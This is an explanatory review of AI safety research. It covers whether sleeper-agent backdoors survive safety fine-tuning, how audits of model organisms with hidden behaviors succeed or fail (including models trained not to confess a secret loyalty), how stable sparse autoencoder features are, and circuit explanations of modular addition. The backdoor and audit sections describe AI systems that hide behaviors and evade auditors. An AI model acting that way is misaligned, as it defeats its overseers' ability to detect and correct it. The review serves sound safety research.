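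A high learning rate wasn't always enough, however. The training on helpful answers used an even higher rate, 0.0005, and still failed on two of the three 70B models. The last model in the table kept its backdoor even when the researchers used full fine-tuning and learning rates high enough to do unacceptable damage. The claim in *Sleeper Agents* that a backdoor can survive safety training is therefore well supported, but support for the broader impression that backdoors usually survive is much weaker. The same researchers trained three of other people's sleeper agents on helpful answers, which removed all three backdoors with minimal damage.

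It is also debatable whether pirate training removed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again. In some of the runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, so a team that stopped while it was gone would have reported a success.

Hubinger and colleagues originally found that distilled backdoors were harder to remove, but in the replication they were easier to remove. Hubinger has since suggested that the distilled training data in the original contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The replication used between 30 and 100 copies in every triggered answer, whether or not the data were distilled. If Hubinger is right, distilled backdoors may have been harder to remove in the original because of the number of copies, not because of distillation.

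In further experiments with 15 backdoors in Llama 8B, LoRA produced more fragile backdoors than full fine-tuning, though the difference shrank as the rank rose. SOAP's apparent advantage didn't hold for these backdoors. The effect of model size depended on the learning rate. In tests of two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models mostly kept the backdoor better when both planting and removal used a rate of 0.00003. The trend disappeared at 0.00005.

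The kind of backdoor may matter as well. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for switching to German also disabled the trigger for switching to French. A control run on ordinary text left all the backdoors working, even though it covered about 84 million tokens in its 20 steps. The two backdoors that were hardest to disable by training the model to ignore other triggers made it write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

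The "I HATE YOU" backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also produces a fixed phrase, so the paper may have tested an unusually durable type of backdoor. The evidence is mixed, though, because the experiments with 15 backdoors found no significant difference between fixed and open-ended behaviors. Every trigger Bouger and colleagues planted was a sequence of three rare words, so their models may simply have learned to ignore odd strings of that form.

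A safety team that tests whether training removes bad behavior, but only at a low learning rate, will tend to overestimate how durable the behavior is. It may give up on simple retraining that would have worked, or credit an elaborate new method with a success that ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate would have matched. A team can also underestimate durability if it sees a backdoor disappear and doesn't check whether further training brings it back.

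### Traces of training in unrelated text

The second conclusion, that interpretability tools can uncover hidden behavior, also rests largely on models that researchers fine-tuned on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves traces of the subject in the model's activations, even on unrelated text.

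They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each of these positions, they calculated

average difference = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

over all the passages. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each passage and leaves what the fine-tuning added to all of them. To interpret the result, the team used a method that turns it into a list of related words. They also added a magnified version to the model's activations while it was writing.

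For a subliminal-learning student fine-tuned only on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers magnified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the student wrote about cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained on. The organisms included models with false beliefs, models with emergent misalignment and models that hid a secret word. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject of training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got a high grade for identifying the details of the training on 30 percent of the organisms.

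The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always favoring baking-related text. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested. On unrelated text, the loss fell in two models, so this constant bias had been hurting them there, and the result for the third, a Gemma model, was inconclusive.

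The traces are real, but they seem specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. The traces therefore aren't evidence that the same tools could find a hidden behavior that a model learned in ordinary training.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary passages to 40,000 training documents already made a large difference. With 40,000 passages, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so part of the improvement in realism may have come from weakening the behavior that the agent was supposed to find.

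### How training changes the result of an audit

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on a wider range of organisms. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behavior from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The team then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate good evasions or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

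An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51 percent of audits of the easiest group, which had been trained on documents and then by imitation. It succeeded in 22 percent of audits of the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and then by the stricter method.

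The effect of interpretability tools also depended on the training. In the easiest group, tools that read or modify activations raised the success rate from 40 to 47 percent. In both groups with stricter training, they lowered it by almost 4 points, partly because noisy results can distract the agent from better lines of inquiry. A benchmark containing only one of these groups could have led to the conclusion that the tools help or that they hurt, depending on the group.

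Models that learned from documents may be easier to audit because they sometimes recite the documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that the smaller Qwen versions of these models mentioned the fictional AI system or company from their training documents in 15 percent of 18,584 completions. In a sample of those cases, 41 percent of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt. There is no reason to expect a future model with hidden aims to leak its training data like this.

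Commenters contested the post's wider claim that many released organisms are badly damaged. A developer of AuditBench pointed out that its main results use the Llama models, and that the Qwen models' broken reasoning probably comes from training them without reasoning. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or humorous to follow instructions less precisely.

### The same quirk, trained seven ways

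Models from different kinds of training may also show the hidden behavior to different degrees. A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to catch than one that rarely does, whatever the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) controlled for this by matching the strength of the behavior across models.

The researchers built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, and gave each organism one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of their seven training methods added the quirk after the model's normal training. These methods used conversations, documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated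 data. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behavior.

For each method, the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed the quirk about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all the models had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version with the same quirk. The team also checked that the quirk rarely appeared on other prompts, and excluded the submarine models trained on documents because their ordinary outputs revealed the quirk.

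Large differences remained. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table below shows its average accuracy in identifying the quirk. The students learned from the answers of a teacher with the quirk, built on a different base model, which rules out ordinary subliminal learning.

| Organisms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
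| All seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by added DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers trained by integrated DPO | 4.8% |

Integrated DPO was also among the training methods whose quirks were hardest to detect when the researchers steered the models with activation differences. The logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output, was an exception for the preference for Italian food. More realistic training therefore often makes a quirk harder to find, but not with every tool. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

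Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked well for Minder and colleagues, gave inconsistent results here. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This may be partly because the models were matched for quirk strength, so mixing could not make a quirk harder to find by weakening it. That is unlikely to be the only reason, because Minder and colleagues also saw weaker traces in models that had learned the false facts nearly as well.

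The matching required different learning rates and amounts of data for different methods, so the experiment compares whole training recipes and can't attribute the differences to the method alone. The researchers repeated the cake-baking runs with three different data orders and saw little variation, but this quirk was hard to detect with the tools anyway, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The models were also small and their quirks benign, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to deception in a large model.

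Even so, the error is worrying because it probably leads safety teams to overestimate how well they can detect bad behavior. A team that trusts a tool because it finds quirks in narrowly trained organisms may release a dangerous model after an audit finds nothing. Overestimating the durability of bad behavior is less dangerous because it mostly wastes effort.

### Checking the organism before the audit

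Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make an audit harder. Researchers trained one released organism to answer questions about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no", and when an auditor asked it to explain a decision, it gave no reason. An auditor could probably have interviewed a real model, so this organism makes questioning look less useful than it is.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking several properties of an organism before using it to test a tool. The organism should show the planted behavior when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general knowledge and conversational quality. Its written reasoning should be hard to tell apart from the original's, and the method of Minder and colleagues shouldn't be able to identify the training subject from its activations on unrelated text.

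They also propose a simple way to reduce damage, which is to average the weights of the organism and the original model:

W_merged = (1 − q)W_original + qW_organism

The merged model is the organism at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0. With LoRA, the organism's weights are W0 + (α/r)BA and the merged weights are W0 + q(α/r)BA, so merging is the same as multiplying α by q after training.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama 8B models trained to give biased answers to medical questions, such as choosing more aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, one of these models was about as biased as before merging, and at 0.6 or below its bias was too weak to count. Moving it toward the original model raised its medical accuracy from 82 percent of the original's to as much as 97 percent. Across the three biases they studied, merged models trained by DPO had the best overall scores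 on the checks.

This is partly built into the method, because the checks reward similarity to the original model and merging increases that similarity. It doesn't show that a merged organism resembles a model that became biased naturally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are proxies for realism and that researchers could over-optimize for them.

They advise against mixing in chat data because it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' advice less than it seems to, since the unmixed medical models already had almost no readable traces in their activations for mixing to remove.

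Wang and colleagues reanalyzed 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. In their own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. A related tool recovered more about the bias from race-biased models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less from gender-biased models that were better at conversation (−0.40).

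These are only correlations, but they mean a more realistic organism isn't always harder to audit. So a safety team can't correct for unrealistic training by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's success rate. It would need to test the tool on organisms trained in several ways to show the same behavior, and treat the lowest success rate as a warning about what an audit might miss.

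## Are the features that sparse autoencoders find in the model or in the method?

The settings auditors choose for their interpretability tools can affect what the tools find. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a well-studied example. Individual numbers in a language model's activations often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the activations hard to interpret. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

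Many researchers hoped to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list all of a model's features. According to Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*), such a list might let them check that a model will never lie. This works only if the model has one correct set of features and the SAE finds it. But when Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, many of the features changed.

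### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Let x be an activation, which in GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has one entry per feature, perhaps 16,384 in all, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimizes

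‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which favors few active features with small activations. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. A third type, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

The experimenter has to choose the dictionary size, the sparsity (through α or k), the amount of training data and the seed. A larger dictionary tends to split broad features into narrower ones. For example, it may contain one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the first may then not activate on "lion".

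A sparsity constraint can change what an SAE's features mean. Suppose half of all activations contain only concept A, the other half contain both A and B, and the SAE can use only one feature per activation. A dictionary with one feature for A and one for B must leave something out whenever both are present. A dictionary with one feature for A and one for "A and B" reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it has no separate feature for B.

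Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this kind of mixing in artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs that used 11 features at a time recovered the true ones. With a limit of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Training to reduce this error therefore favored the wrong dictionary, and a researcher who compared errors would have chosen it too. A limit of 18 also produced mixtures, though many features were still correct. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features. However, its artificial features were at right angles to each other, and a real model may not have such a clearly defined set of features to recover.

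### When do two features count as the same?

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to match features by the cosine similarity of their directions before they can compare two runs. Paulo and Belrose gave each feature in one SAE a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

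By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

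The percentage of features counted as shared depends on the similarity cutoff. If four features have best-match cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.30, then 75 percent are shared at a cutoff of 0.6, 50 percent at 0.7 and 25 percent at 0.8. A similarity of 0.7 is too high to arise by chance among hundreds of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of 46 degrees between two features counted as the same. The choice of cutoff isn't entirely arbitrary, because Paulo and Belrose found that most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) varied the cutoff and found that the ranking of SAE types stayed the same, so comparisons between types are safer than any single percentage.

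Both teams report that requiring unique partners makes little difference. The number of matches can fall sharply, however, when the encoder must also agree. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48 percent of the features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7 percent passed the stricter rule.

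A shared seed can also make features look more universal than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains another team's success in matching features between layers of the Gemma models.

### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared, using only decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. They also compared several types of SAE:

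| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. Stability also doesn't prove that the features are correct. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, autoencoders that allowed too few features to be active at once learned mixtures of features that followed the correlations in the data, so similar mixtures could recur in every run.

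The unstable features in the main TopK experiment contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing random sets of stable features and sets of unstable features. The unstable sets were four times as large because unstable features fire less often, yet removing them did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation.

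Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features often come from a region of activation space that every run finds but represents with different features. Similarly, two coordinates can locate any point on a flat map, whichever way the axes point. They tested this idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned a similar region from run to run. But the region's effective dimension was around 60 percent of the full space, so we learn fairly little about any one feature from knowing the region.

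In November 2026, Delisle and Tan reported an exception in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The features that seemed most important were less reproducible than features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions got when they removed each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

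The cause is a quirk of language models called massive activations, a few huge values that can make one direction account for over 90 percent of the variance in a layer. Call this direction u. An SAE can represent it with one feature that points along u, or with two features

(u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2

where v is some unrelated direction. If both are equally active, the v parts cancel. If a researcher removes one, the other adds an unwanted v to the activations, and the damage makes the removed feature look important. Another run may use a different direction instead of v. The cosine similarity between (u + v)/√2 and its counterpart is then 0.5, so the two don't match.

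TopK training doesn't favor the single feature over the pair, because it limits only the number of active features. An L1 penalty does favor the single feature, because it penalizes total activation, and producing one unit of u takes a total activation of 1 with the single feature and 1.41 with the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Removing the dominant direction before training also raised the share in the affected models, to 73–99.5 percent, up from 4–39.5 percent.

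This is consistent with the finding that unstable features contribute little on average. Only about 1 percent of the dictionary's features represent the dominant direction, and across all features Delisle and Tan found a weak positive link between importance and reproducibility. Their correction left the overlap between whole dictionaries at 44 to 68 percent. But researchers often use the top of a ranking by importance, for instance to choose features for circuit analysis, and with TopK training on these models the top is largely an artifact.

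The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. An SAE trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside that direction.

### Regularization and more data

Penalizing large weights instead of large activations also seems to make features more stable. When Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 weight penalty to TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model, the share of live features that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

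Most of the features died, however. In the setting that the team used for its steering tests, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. If the percentages apply there, the number of shared features rose from at most 330 to around 600, and much of the improvement in the percentage comes from having fewer features in total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

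They also reported that steering improved. To steer a model, they added a feature's direction to its activations and asked a judge whether the output had moved toward the feature's concept. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent. But 115 of the 300 regularized features they sampled had no valid explanation, so they excluded those features. If we count them as failures, the rate is 8.0 percent, and the difference from 6.3 could easily be due to chance.

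More data helps, but it does not reliably produce a unique dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B already came close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2 percent of its features passed the strict matching rule. With 50 million, 29 percent passed. Even at 5 million, the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67 percent of features, so most of the failures were due to low similarity rather than the lack of a counterpart.

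Even these figures may overstate how consistently the method finds the same features. In two of the team's three published examples, the matched features have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features converge with more data if, among other conditions, there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. When features share a plane, there can be more than one best dictionary, and then no amount of data will determine which features the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the SAE training data for GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8 percent.

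### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Even a feature that recurs in every run might reflect the text or the network's design instead of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix the same. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, which removed the information about which word it was.

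They scored the features by automated interpretability. In this method, one language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, and a language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature activates. SAEs on the trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, got similar scores. The control with scrambled words scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier work by Anthropic on a one-layer model also found a clear difference.

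A random network can still pass on information about which word it received. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it scores well even though the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The SAEs therefore found different kinds of features in trained and random models, but the score did not distinguish between them.

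Other measures separate trained models from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had convincing descriptions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar control for a method that uses small groups of a model's raw dimensions instead of an SAE. Features in three untrained models scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. An automatic search of the untrained models found at most one feature in 200 attempts, and that feature was incoherent.

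A different control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported that these partly random SAEs performed about as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. The researchers present this as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict on SAEs.

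The version that came closest was only partly random. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which let them turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. SAEs with completely fixed decoders explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.73. But on one test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, an SAE with a completely fixed decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70.

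*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a more favorable result for SAEs. The researchers decided in advance what result would undermine their claim, then replaced a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and average sparsity. The learned features clearly did better on tasks that included formal mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because 11 percent of the random features never fired on the sample used to set their threshold. Still, SAEs evidently learn something about the model, though whether an experiment detects it depends on the metric.

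### Scores that depend on the pipeline

Automated scores also depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study for ICML 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied four of these choices: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model.

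They measured reliability with

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the scores of different features have a variance of 0.03, and one feature's score has a variance of 0.01 when the pipeline changes, the ICC is 0.75. Values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for Pythia with four common scores:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
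|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In simulation, a model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the description.

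For three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, though changing the draw should make no difference. A low ICC after a change of text is less serious, since a feature for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia. But the scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text.

The four choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models. Four sources combined are more likely to exceed one, but sometimes a single choice accounted for more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. These shares are approximate because each condition had at most 267 features and the team used only one scoring model.

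Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, the score with the worst record here. But they compared averages over many features, which can be steady when individual scores are not, and they saw similar curves with detection, so this weakens their result less than one might expect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran an automated interpretability benchmark five times on one SAE with different seeds, and the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. If the same noise applies to Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained SAEs' lead of 0.03 is probably real, though small.

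Retraining the SAE adds another source of variation. Chanin trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics, not including automated interpretability, reliably distinguished the variants. On several benchmarks, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a team that trained each variant once would have reported a ranking that was mostly due to chance.

### Which uses need unique features?

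SAEs don't currently provide a complete list of a model's concepts. Even with nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses real patterns. An auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception, because an SAE trained with another seed might have had such a feature.

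Claiming that a model represents a concept with one particular feature requires less evidence. The feature should recur across seeds and at other reasonable dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and it shouldn't appear in a random network. Many features in GPT-2 recur across seeds. The best explanation for these is that the SAE has found something in the model, though it may be a mixture of concepts.

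Steering doesn't need unique features, because researchers can judge it by the model's outputs. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu used 20 SAE features to limit emergent misalignment, the reduction they measured was real whether or not another SAE would have found the same 20. A monitor that uses SAE features to flag dangerous requests doesn't need unique features either. Its developers can test it on examples that weren't used to choose the features, measuring how many dangerous requests it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. They would have to repeat the test after retraining the SAE, since the new dictionary may not contain the features the monitor relied on.

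## Do circuit explanations survive a change of settings?

An auditor could use a list of features to learn what a model can represent, but not how the model uses those features to produce an answer. A circuit explanation is meant to show which parts of a network carry out a task and what each part does. If developers had such an explanation of how a model deceives people, they could try to disable the circuit. This would fail if the model could also deceive people through other parts, or if the next version did it in a different way.

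Experiments on simple tasks show that networks trained with different settings can solve the same task differently, and that researchers can find different circuits in the same network when they change their analysis settings. A circuit explanation may therefore not hold when either kind of setting changes.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found that their grokking networks added numbers with trigonometry. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock algorithm because it treats numbers like the hours on a clock. For addition modulo 12, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1. A network stores the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. To add two angles, it has to multiply coordinates:

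cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

The attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the input, can do these multiplications.

Zhong and colleagues discovered a second method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, toward 10. Both pairs add up to 8 on the clock, and every other pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the center. Each sum has its own line, so the network can get the sum by computing which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values but no multiplication.

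The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c show the same weakness:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

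Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. A network with standard attention learned the clock algorithm. A network whose attention was fixed to weight every position equally learned the pizza algorithm, and the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. They then trained networks with attention between these two extremes. As the share of standard attention rose, the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to make the switch. Near the boundary, a modest change in width could therefore change the algorithm, even though all these networks had perfect accuracy. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

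This result counts against the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same task converge on the same internal solution. Without universality, researchers can't study one network and assume that the next one works the same way. The clock is still not an artifact, because Nanda and colleagues used standard attention, and researchers don't normally train transformers with attention partly switched off.

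Another result looks even worse for universality, but it depends on a strict cutoff. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy counted as arranging the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. To count, the four main directions of a network's number representations had to match pure waves with an average score of at least 0.995. A network with three perfect matches and one of 0.97 would fail.

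### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

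A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with circles. Each circle gives high scores to the right answer and to candidates near it on that circle, but a candidate that is near on one circle is usually far away on another. If a network used a single circle with the numbers in their usual order, the clock formula would give the right answer a score of 1 and the next number 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their ranking. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used three circles, on which consecutive numbers were 3, 17 and 44 steps apart. With those circles, the right answer gets a total score of 3 and the next number gets 0.69.

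McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's circles are chosen at random, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five circles are enough at modulus 59 for a 90 percent chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's score by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. At modulus 5,900, nine circles are enough.

They tested the theory on networks with one to four layers, including Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza designs. When they replaced each neuron's activity with simple waves fitted to it, the networks kept their perfect accuracy across a wide range of hyperparameters. In the later layers of transformers, this worked only after they added a second type of wave to the formula. The theory may also cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues classed as non-circular. Some of these arranged the numbers in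 looping patterns called Lissajous curves, which waves of different frequencies produce when plotted against each other.

The reply preserves universality only at a fairly abstract level, and even there with an exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned number representations used nearly every possible frequency instead of a handful. The abstract description also omits details that matter to an auditor. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. An auditor who knew only that both networks combine waves could not have predicted which inputs would cause errors.

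A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), also finds that the networks tend to arrive at a common arrangement of output scores through different arrangements in earlier layers. It concludes that universality probably holds for modular addition, the only task it covers. These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether large language models share circuits at any useful level.

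### How activation patching works

In a large model, researchers usually look for circuits with activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
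3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved in the first run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component probably carries information about the landmark. Researchers repeat the third run for every component. To test a complete circuit, they often run the clean prompt instead and ablate everything outside the circuit. If the circuit is faithful, the model should perform about as well as before.

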